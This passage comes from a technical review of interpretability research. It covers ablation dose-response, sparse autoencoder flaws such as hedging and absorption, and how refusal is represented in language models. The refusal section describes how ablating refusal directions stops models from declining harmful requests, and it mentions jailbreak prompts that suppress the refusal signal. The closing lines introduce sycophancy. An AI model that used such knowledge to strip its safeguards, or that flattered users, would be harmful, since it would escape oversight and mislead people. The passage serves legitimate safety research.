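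E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ is the strength of the coupling. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the primary signal weakens, and the paper calls r a *counterweight*. If γ is positive, r passes the signal on, and the paper calls it a *relay*. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, averaged over true and false statements, the fitted line is roughly −0.22 − 0.73λ. The neuron normally contributes −0.94, so it opposes the correct verdict. It contributes −0.22 at the midpoint and +0.51 at full reversal. Someone who saw only the change after an ablation might conclude that the neuron had started to compensate for the lost signal.

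Common ablations apply doses that the researcher doesn't choose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is further from normal than the false statement's value. On the false statement, the same edit gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that one or two neurons carried more than half of each model's verdict. They then examined 81 later directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 as relays. The coupling also tended to be stronger when the two components' weights were more closely aligned, as one would expect of a fixed connection.

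The evidence for a straight line is weaker than that for a gradual response. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. But a curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the squared error, relative to the statistical uncertainty. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows a smooth response, not necessarily a linear one. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the line doesn't apply there.

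They repeated the experiment on the name task, using two of the three name movers as the primary signal. Seven of ten heads in later layers had a reliable negative slope and a nearly straight response. The largest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover. Of the eight known backups that *Conditional Co-Ablation* counts, four followed the line, two had slopes that could be zero, and two are in the same layer as the edited heads, where the edit can't affect them.

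### What would separate the accounts

The two accounts can both be correct about the same head. Suppose a primary head contributes P = 1, and a later head contributes 0.6 − 0.4P. The later head normally adds 0.2, and the same formula gives 0.6 once the primary head is removed. Conditional co-ablation would identify the later head as a backup because its effect has grown. Under the dose account, it would be a counterweight with a slope of −0.4. A positive interaction between the two heads is therefore not evidence that anything switched on. The interaction here is 0.4 even though every step is linear, because removing the later head also removes the primary head's influence through it.

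The methods give different results for pure erasure. If a later head contributes −0.7P, removing the primary head shrinks the later head's effect from 0.7 to 0. This softens the loss from the removal, but it also makes the later head's co-ablation score negative. A search for backups would rank the later head near the bottom, while the dose experiment would identify it as a strong counterweight.

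The word "counterweight" can also mislead, because a component can have a negative slope and still normally contribute to the answer, as the head that adds 0.2 does. The eight known backups together add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so as a group they are already active and push toward the correct name.

The accounts differ on what happens when the primary signal is only partly removed. A head that switches on should stay at its normal level until the signal falls below some threshold, whereas a fixed coupling should produce a response from the first small reduction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, and the average effect of removing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This favors a fixed coupling, but only for the average over backups and prompts, because heads that switch on at different thresholds could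 produce the same smooth average. The slopes that Ahmad and colleagues report are also averages over prompts.

A decisive test would therefore measure each backup separately on each prompt, using many small doses and the same primary heads and measure of contribution for both accounts. Without such a test, the results for the seventh head in the eleventh layer are hard to compare. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the researchers set all three name movers to zero. Ahmad and colleagues find a slope of only −0.012 for it, which could be zero, but they swapped the activations of two name movers and measured the head's total effect. The head might switch on only after a large loss, respond mainly to the third name mover, or change its direct contribution in a way that later components cancel. If small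 doses predict the response to full removal, researchers could estimate how much of a component's effect is hidden by compensation without pushing the model into an unnatural state. But if the head switches on at a threshold, only a large edit would reveal that it is a backup.

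## When an SAE mixes or splits correlated concepts

Attention heads and neurons are fixed parts of a network, but an SAE's latents come from a second training run. That run can merge two concepts into one latent or spread one concept over many. Ablating such a latent correctly measures the latent's effect, but this is not the effect of the concept the latent is named after. Correlation between concepts makes merging and some forms of splitting more likely.

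### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial activations built from two known features. The features had perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂, and each was either absent or present at a strength of about 1. Ideally, the latent would track feature 1 and ignore feature 2. The SAE reliably learned such a latent when the features were independent, but often mixed in some of feature 2 when they were correlated.

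A short calculation shows why. Suppose the latent is active exactly when feature 1 is present. The SAE's constant term can supply the average amount of feature 2 found when the latent is off. To minimise the squared error, the latent must then add

d = v₁ + (p − q)·v₂,

where p is the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present, and q is its probability when feature 1 is absent. The table applies this formula to the probabilities that the researchers used.

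| Relation between the features | p | q | Amount of v₂ in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained SAEs showed the same signs. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, the latent's cosine with v₂ was about a quarter of its cosine with v₁. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing in the positively correlated case but not in the last two cases. The researchers call this mixing *feature hedging*, since the latent reconstructs both features imperfectly instead of one perfectly. An SAE with a second latent learned both correlated features correctly, unless one occurred only with the other.

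Language models probably represent more features than any SAE has latents, so the same thing should happen in SAEs trained on them. To test this, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs they had trained on Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new latent's direction. Old latents did shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones at every SAE size from 128 to 65,536 latents, though much less in the larger SAEs. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took over part of an older latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages mostly use to link to style sheets.

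The attribution score can go to the wrong concept. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for both features in the running example, "refuse" (X₁) and "harm recognised" (X₂). If their directions are perpendicular, the best single direction lies halfway between them. Ignoring the rule that latents can't be negative, ablating this latent changes Y by (X₁ + X₂)/2, which gives an expected squared error of 0.95. The error would be the same if the later layers read X₂ instead of X₁. A researcher who labeled the latent "harm" based on the texts that activate it would credit harm with an effect that belongs to refusal.

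### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few of them are allowed to be active at once. Researchers usually choose L0, the average number of active latents per token, as a compromise between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, which is the number of features actually present.

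The first experiment used five artificial features, with two present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in part of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, these latents mixed in a negative part of it.

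Reconstruction error is again the cause. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. A dictionary of the true features, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so comparing the two by reconstruction would have favored the wrong dictionary. Too low an L0 affected every latent, while too high an L0 also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

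In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, SAEs were most useful for predicting labeled concepts at an L0 of around 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a check that needs no labels, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which rises when many latents share parts of the same features. They recommend it for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, because the curve of this average against L0 is sometimes too flat to identify the best value. An SAE may not have a single correct L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

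Steering with a mixed latent changes several concepts at once, perhaps in a combination that the model never produces without steering. The latent's negative components are especially hard to interpret, because the opposite of a feature's direction may not represent anything.

Other kinds of SAE reduce these problems but do not remove them. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies, and trained five types of SAE on them. None recovered the features perfectly. The Matryoshka SAE recovered them best, although its overall reconstruction was poor. Its training also requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own.

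### Splitting and absorption

In *feature splitting*, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to interpret, but splitting lowers the score of each latent. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the output whenever it is present, and an SAE splits it into ten latents that each cover a tenth of the cases. Ablating any one of them lowers the output by only 0.1 on average across all the cases. Another concept with an average effect of 0.2 and a single latent would rank above all ten.

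*Absorption* is harder to notice. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE with a separate latent for each would activate both on "short". It can reduce the sparsity penalty by including the "starts with S" direction in the "short" latent and keeping the general latent off. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general latent now has an exception that is missing from its label.

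The researchers found this exact case. One latent fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter, ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. That effect disappeared once they removed the probe direction from the latent, so it came from the absorbed part.

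On this word, the general latent scores zero even though the model uses the concept, and a latent with a different name gets the credit. Averaging over many words would still give the general latent a high score and hide the exceptions. The same could happen with a latent for harmful requests if a more specific latent, such as one for malware, had absorbed some of them. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

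Larger SAEs have less hedging but more absorption, so changing the size of the SAE does not solve both problems. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their smaller parts have hedging. *Feature Hedging* proposes weighting those parts so that the two errors partly cancel. This weighting improved several benchmark scores for Gemma-2-2B but removed neither error.

### Known concepts with controlled correlations

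Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate about 383,000 training sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They varied the correlation between two of these values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, from 0 to 1, and trained SAEs and probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

For each concept, they chose the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with the label on the training sentences. They then measured that correlation on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. A latent that responded to "positive science" instead of "positive" would have a lower correlation on these sentences.

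Most methods got worse once the training correlation exceeded 0.5, including the probes, which had the correct labels. The sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between pairs of activations, did not get worse until the correlation reached 1. The language models stayed the same, so the decline came from the methods and not from any change in how the models represent the concepts.

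Even without strong correlations, each concept was spread over many latents, although most latents were informative about only one concept. To count the latents per concept, the researchers trained probes that could use only a limited number of them. For most SAE types, the probes improved little beyond about ten latents, but with standard ReLU SAEs they were still improving between 10 and 50. Testing only the single best latent would therefore miss much of the concept.

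### Independence, selectivity and disjointness

The latents looked well separated when the researchers only read them, so they next tested whether each could change its concept alone. For each concept value, they used gradients to choose a latent, set it to five times its highest recorded activation, and used probes at the last layer to measure the change in every concept. Let Δᵢⱼ be the size of the change in concept j when the experimenter steers the latent chosen for concept i. The two scores are

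selectivity of latent i = Δᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Δᵢⱼ and independence of concept i = Δᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Δⱼᵢ,

where the sums leave out i and other values of the same concept. Selectivity is high if the latent changes little besides its own concept. Independence is high if the latents for other concepts leave concept i alone.

The average scores were low, between 0.21 and 0.42 for independence and between 0.25 and 0.62 for selectivity. A selectivity of 0.3 means that the combined side effects were more than three times as large as the intended effect, though the intended effect could still be the largest single one. A few latents scored much higher, with selectivity reaching 2.74. Raising the correlation in the SAE's training data from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference, so that correlation probably did not cause most of the side effects. Some may come from the size of the push, and others from connections between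 concepts in the language model.

The researchers call two latents *disjoint* if steering both has the same effect as adding up their separate effects. The nearly exact sums mentioned earlier, which explain 93% to 100% of the variance, meet this standard. Disjoint latents can still have poor selectivity. If one raises sentiment by 1 and tense by 0.5, and the other raises sentiment by 0.5 and tense by 1, steering both raises each concept by 1.5.

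Additive effects do not prove the researchers' view that the latents act on separate subspaces. If the later layers respond linearly, the effects of any two directions add up, even when the directions overlap. The test does show that measuring two latents separately is enough to predict their joint effect, at least for four concepts in short generated sentences.

### Crossing the concepts

Researchers can remove the correlation from the data by choosing better prompts before they apply any method. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for computer code, but all the code in the data contains Spanish text and all the prose is in English. A probe trained on these two groups could learn either difference. Adding code with English text and prose in Spanish fixes this, because each concept then varies while the other stays fixed.

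The calculation is simple if the two concepts have additive effects on the activations. Let

h = m + s·a + t·b,

where s is 1 for Spanish and −1 for English, t is 1 for code and −1 for prose, and m is the overall average. With only Spanish code and English prose, the difference between the two averages is 2(a + b). On Spanish prose, which the probe has not seen, the projection onto a + b relative to the average is proportional to

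(a − b)ᵀ(a + b) = |a|² − |b|².

Suppose a probe uses the difference between the average activations for Spanish code and English prose. It will mostly separate examples by whichever concept moves the activations further. If language moves them by 3 and code by 1, the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code. If the data also includes Spanish prose and English code, with all four groups in equal numbers, language cancels out of the difference between the code and prose averages, and only the effect of code remains.

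Researchers tried this with pairs drawn from 37 text features in Qwen3-1.7B. They trained classifiers on two opposite cells of each two-by-two grid and tested them on the other two. A single number per feature, its *feature strength*, predicted which feature the classifier would follow in more than 90% of pairs. For probes, strength closely tracked how far a feature moved the average activation, as the formula implies. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a probe trained on uncrossed examples of sycophancy could easily learn an accompanying feature instead. Adding a third cell to the training data, labeled by the weaker feature, usually corrected the classifier on the fourth, but often failed when the other feature was much stronger.

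Crossed prompts can also test an existing latent. If it fires on Spanish code but not on English prose, its label could be "Spanish" or "code". If it also fires on Spanish prose but not on English code, that would support "Spanish". If it fires on neither, that would suggest it represents the combination. Crossing the prompts does not make the directions perpendicular, and testing whether later layers use the latent requires an edit.

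If the concepts are perfectly correlated, s always equals t, and the data contain only the sum a + b. Adding any vector c to a and subtracting it from b would leave the fit unchanged. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate such concepts without further assumptions, though in theory a couple of examples in which they differ are enough. In practice, noise means that more examples are needed, especially when the correlation is close to 1.

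Editing the network solves only part of this problem. A researcher can add any direction to the activations and see what changes, but has no basis in the data for calling one part of a + b "language" and the rest "code".

### Does a latent survive another training run?

If a latent reflects the language model and not just one SAE, a second SAE trained from a different random start should learn it too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share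 only to about 8%.

The researchers then removed random groups of stable and unstable latents, using four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. Removing the unstable groups still had much less effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions. But in Delisle and Tan's earlier result, few of the 50 latents with the largest zero-ablation effects in GPT-2 had a match in another SAE. Removing random groups measures the effect of typical latents, so it doesn't establish that the highest-ranked latents are stable.

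Stability across training runs does not show that a latent is correct either. Hedging lowers the training loss, so SAEs trained from different initializations may well learn the same mixture. In GPT-2, SAEs with 32 active latents were more stable than those with 80, even though having too few active latents can cause mixing.

Two latents with matching directions may also fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP by separately ablating a latent and its best match in another SAE, then comparing the changes in the model's output. Li counted the effect as reproduced if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from ablating the original latent.

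By this standard, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed in the three settings. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the successes were not due to chance. All the pairs that passed had similar directions for both reading and writing the latent, but in the worst setting 208 of the 512 pairs with similar directions failed. Li correctly predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs by comparing what the two latents add at the edited layer, without running the later layers. Li did not test language models, so the percentages may not apply to them, but the same check would work there.

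### Scoring groups of latents

Some instability may arise because SAEs find the same subspace but divide it into latents differently. Suppose two independent quantities, Z₁ and Z₂, each have variance 1, and the output equals Z₁. One SAE has a latent for each quantity, and ablating them separately gives errors of 1 and 0. Another SAE has latents along the two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and ablating either one gives an error of 0.5. Ablating both gives an error of 1 in either SAE, so the pair's score does not depend on how the SAE divided the plane.

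Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of such regions. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared from one SAE to another, but the subspaces they covered together closely matched. The same happened with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that shared subspaces can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in real models.

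There is less evidence that groups have more reproducible effects. Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE. In the best setting, this raised the number of successes only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations, where matched latents from different SAE runs had an average cosine of only about 0.35. The latents' causal effects were still similarly localised across separately trained networks. However, that comparison varied the network's random initialisation, so it does not directly test whether a group's effect persists when the SAE is retrained.

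Groups can still give clear results within one analysis. *ADAG* (2026) automatically clusters neurons with related roles and ablates each cluster. On one prompt, a model gave the answer "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a cluster labeled as being about capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas". Ablating a cluster for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect.

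A group of latents needs its own controls, because removing more latents tends to do more damage. One control is to remove random groups of similar size and activity. Another is to test selectivity. One of the benchmarks described in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) removes the set of latents that matter most to a probe for one profession, then compares that probe's loss of accuracy with the average loss for three other professions. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a cluster with the best single latent, because a cluster can look like a joint representation even when one member predicts just as well alone.

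A group's ablation effect, like its LOCO score, does not show which members matter. A group containing both X₁ and X₂ would receive full credit for refusal in version A and in version B.

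## Refusal: recognising harm, deciding to refuse and wording the refusal

A single direction can also combine several properties, and its effect on behavior may not show which of them the model uses. This is a particular problem in research on refusal, which usually starts by comparing requests that a model refuses with requests that it answers. The two groups differ in whether the request is harmful, whether the model decides to refuse, and whether the reply uses apologetic wording such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". A direction computed as the difference between the groups' average activations therefore combines all three properties.

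### What the average difference contains

The additive model used earlier for language and code extends to these three properties:

h = m + s·a + t·b + u·c.

Again, m is the overall average, and s is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The variable t is 1 if the model is about to decline and −1 otherwise, and u is 1 if it is about to use refusal wording and −1 otherwise. In the usual data, s, t and u are all 1 in one set of prompts and all −1 in the other, so the difference between the averages is 2(a + b + c). Researchers would call this the refusal direction. If a, b and c are perpendicular and have lengths 3, 2 and 1, it mostly represents harm, because its cosine is 0.80 with harm, 0.53 with declining and 0.27 with wording.

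Ablating this direction does not show which property causes the refusal. The activation on a typical refused request differs from the average by a + b + c, which lies entirely along this direction. Ablation moves the activation back to the average, which removes all three properties at once, so the refusal would stop whichever one later layers use.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued that one direction controls whether a chat model refuses. Their prompt selection made it hard to separate recognising harm, deciding to refuse and wording the refusal. They scored refusal by the probability that the reply would open with a typical refusal word, such as "I". In their validation and test sets, they kept harmful requests only if this score indicated refusal, and harmless ones only if it did not. This excluded the most informative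 cases, which are harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

Researchers still find refusal directions by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 of each. The two sets come from different collections, so they may also differ in topic and style.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea of a single refusal direction. They used gradients, rather than comparing averages, to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must prevent refusals but leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

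The directions found by the search were more specific to refusal than the average difference. In seven models, removing the average-difference direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Removing the new direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 points. A smaller drop would be expected if the average difference also contains properties unrelated to refusal, but the search penalised side effects, so some improvement was likely anyway.

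They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given N perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N of length 1, a refusal cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Negative weights are not allowed because they could make the parts work against each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Higher-dimensional cones contained more directions with weak effects, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

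A model with a five-dimensional refusal cone may have only one mechanism for refusing. Suppose the model refuses whenever the projection of its activation onto a single direction v exceeds 0.9. Let v have the same cosine, 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, with each of the five perpendicular directions that span the cone. If the activation on some prompt is exactly v, the projection is 1. Removing any one of the five directions from the activation lowers the projection to 0.8, so the model no longer refuses. Every other direction in the cone is closer to v, so removing it has a larger effect. The whole cone therefore controls refusal, even though refusal depends on the projection onto only one direction.

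### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

To find out whether the directions work separately, Wollschläger and colleagues needed a definition of independence. Perpendicular directions are independent only in a limited sense. If v₁ᵀv₂ = 0, removing v₂ from an activation x leaves its projection onto v₁ unchanged:

v₁ᵀ(x − v₂v₂ᵀx) = v₁ᵀx.

This holds at the point of the edit, but later layers may depend on what the edit removed. In version B of the running example, the model computes "refuse" (X₁) from "harm recognised" (X₂). Suppose one layer writes X₂ along v₂, and a later layer reads it and writes X₁ along v₁. Removing v₂ between these layers reduces X₁ to √0.19·E, so its variance falls from 1 to 0.19, even though v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular.

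The same thing happened in real models. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the average-difference direction, then removed each in turn on 128 harmful requests. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions v₁ and v₂ are *representationally independent* over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

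cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, v₁) = cos(x̃₂⁽ˡ⁾, v₁) and cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, v₂) = cos(x̃₁⁽ˡ⁾, v₂).

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the normal activation at layer l. The activation x̃₂⁽ˡ⁾ comes from a run in which the experimenter removes v₂ after every layer, so each layer receives input with v₂ already removed. The activation x̃₁⁽ˡ⁾ comes from the same procedure with v₁. This means that removing one direction must not change how strongly the other is present at any layer. Exact equality is rare, partly because removing v₂ shortens the activation, which changes its cosine with v₁ even if its projection onto v₁ stays the same. The researchers therefore looked for directions that kept the differences small.

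They found several such directions that also affected refusal. The effects weakened as they required each new direction to be independent of more earlier ones. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, though each additional direction added less. They take this as evidence of distinct mechanisms. They acknowledge that they optimised all the directions toward the same target replies, which may have made distinct mechanisms harder to find.

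Two directions can be representationally independent even if one of them doesn't affect refusal. In version A, where a common cause drives X₁ and X₂, the two directions pass the test apart from the small change in length, but X₂ has no effect on refusal.

A complementary test measures behavior instead of activations. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) studied two nearly perpendicular directions that affect how much a model bases its answers on the supplied text. The researchers added one direction while continuously removing the other. The added direction kept its effect in three of four tests, and the fourth result was not statistically significant.

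### Recognising harm without refusing

Independence between refusal directions does not show whether any of them represents harm. To separate harm from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also includes harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. The paper compares activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after markers that the chat format adds.

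When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. When it refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for harmless requests at first and those for refused requests later. The activations therefore reflected whether the request was harmful at the end of the request and the model's decision at the end of the prompt.

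Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish the two. They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table gives the typical answers they report.

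| Request | No edit | Harm direction changed | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The results for the harm direction are good evidence that it affects the model's judgment, because a direction that only produced refusal words would not change "No" to "Certainly".

The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction leaves the judgment of harm unchanged, because the answer for harmless requests stays "No". But a refusal direction might produce "No" regardless of the question, and the answer for harmful requests does change to "No". When a reader raised a related concern online, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words, and might not make the model decline to answer.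 Reversing the answers, so that "No" means harmful, would help to distinguish a change in the model's judgment from a tendency to say "No".

The harm result has been only partly reproduced. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's judgments. It reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's judgments at first, but none in a rerun that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size.

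The measured relation between the harm and refusal directions also depends on how researchers define them. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 between the two directions at the end of the request, but acknowledges that this figure is nearly meaningless because the sets of prompts used to define them overlapped. The cosine was 0.49 in the model's written reasoning, where the overlap was smaller, and 0.16 between the harm direction at the request and a refusal direction further downstream.

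Models can also represent harm without having learned to refuse. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) distinguished harmful from harmless requests using the activations of 12 models, including base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and models altered to refuse less. Reblitz-Richardson computed the same average difference in OLMo-3 before and after assistant training. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.155, so training had apparently created most of the refusal direction.

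Changing the harm direction changes refusal, which fits version B better than version A. The two directions have a cosine of only 0.1, so their overlap probably explains little of the effect. However, the harmful requests that the model accepted show that recognising harm does not always lead to refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to get around a model's refusals lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Their monitor, which classifies requests by the harm signal, performed about as well as a separate model trained for the purpose. *HARC* (2026) instead trains models to link the two directions more closely.

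Refusal is easier to separate from moral judgment in some models than in others. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the model's accuracy in judging right and wrong fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The direction credited with refusal in Llama therefore also contributes to moral judgment.

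### Different ways of refusing

The wording of a refusal can vary while the decision stays the same. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals by their form, found apologies or expressions of regret in 14% of Qwen3-8B's refusals and 61% of Qwen3-32B's. A direction that represents apology could therefore look important for refusal in one model but not the other.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests, while others contained requests that the model could not fulfil or that left out necessary information. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused both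 harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, whether by citing a policy, asking for missing information or politely changing the subject.

The moderate cosines may partly reflect a shared comparison group, because most of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts are perpendicular vectors p, q and m of equal length. The two refusal directions, p − m and q − m, then have a cosine of 0.5, even though the cosine between p and q is 0. Both directions also point away from ordinary helpful answers, which could help explain why they have similar effects.

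Removing the safety direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused some incomplete or impossible requests, so those refusals must have some other source.

Joad and colleagues also compared SAE latents across the 11 sets and found a shared core, plus others linked to particular styles and subjects. They chose the latents by comparing how often each one fired on harmful requests that the model refused and on harmless requests that it answered. This is the same contrast as before, so a latent could be selected for tracking harm, the decision to refuse or the wording of the refusal. They tested the latents in groups of ten, which cannot show how much each one contributed.

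### A latent for the opening word

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested single latents in a different kind of refusal, where a model declines to answer a factual question because it lacks the information. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B and compared 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers. Nearly all the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

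A probe on the activations just before the reply could predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Kazei used an SAE to break down the probe's direction into several latents, most of them related to polite, official or hesitant wording. The table shows four of the latents.

| Latent | Active on refusals | Active on wrong answers | Result of strengthening it on 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
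| Hedging | 82% | 12% | Not reported |
| Official wording | 97% | 40% | Not reported |
| Opening word "As" | 100% | 49% | All 30 replies switched to a refusal opening |
| Apology | 97% | Not reported | No reply opened with an apology |

This is a real case of the running example. The hedging latent, which resembles X₂, distinguished refusals from wrong answers better than any other latent in the group. The opening-word latent, which resembles X₁, came fourth, so a ranking by association would have put it below three others even though it is the one with the demonstrated effect.

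Kazei concludes that only the opening-word latent carries the causal effect. That is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete because Kazei did not test most of the other latents separately. Strengthening the apology latent also led to refusals in eight of 60 replies (13%), compared with 17 of 60 for the opening-word latent. All eight refusals opened with "There". Random directions produced refusals in up to 13% of replies, so the apology latent's effect may come simply from the size of the edit.

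The SAE adds some uncertainty. Its developers trained it on the base version of the model, and it explained only about half of the variance in the activations. Kazei notes that some latents may therefore be split or may have absorbed parts of others.

The experiment also tests what causes a refusal's opening words, which is not the same as testing what causes the decision to refuse. Kazei edited the activation after the last layer, where an edit can change only the next word. Strengthening the opening-word latent made every reply start like a refusal, but only about 30% ended as one. The others gave an answer, as in "As of 2024, the film was directed by …". Forcing the model to begin with "As", without editing any activation, produced refusals 37% of the time. The hedging latent could still reflect an earlier computation that helps the model decide to refuse, which an edit at this point would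 miss.

In Kazei's data, a difference of averages also picked up the topic of the questions. The average activation on refusals minus the average on wrong answers had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the probe's direction. This difference promoted "as", but also words such as "current" and "currently", because all the refused questions were about recent events. The probe was less affected by the topic.

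The directions of the probe and the opening-word latent were nearly perpendicular (81° apart), yet strengthening either one made the model start with a refusal phrase. Kazei attributes the probe's effect to the small part of its direction that lies along the latent. This is similar to the earlier cone example, where many directions control refusal through a single one that the model reads. No one has tested whether the direction Kazei found is also involved in refusing harmful requests.

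## Sycophancy: agreement, praise and the limits of one direction

Like refusal, sycophancy is one word for several behaviors. A direction computed from replies that accept a user's mistake and also flatter the user will mix agreement with praise. Agreement is also often correct. To attribute sycophancy to a feature, a researcher therefore has to show that the feature doesn't simply represent agreement or praise.

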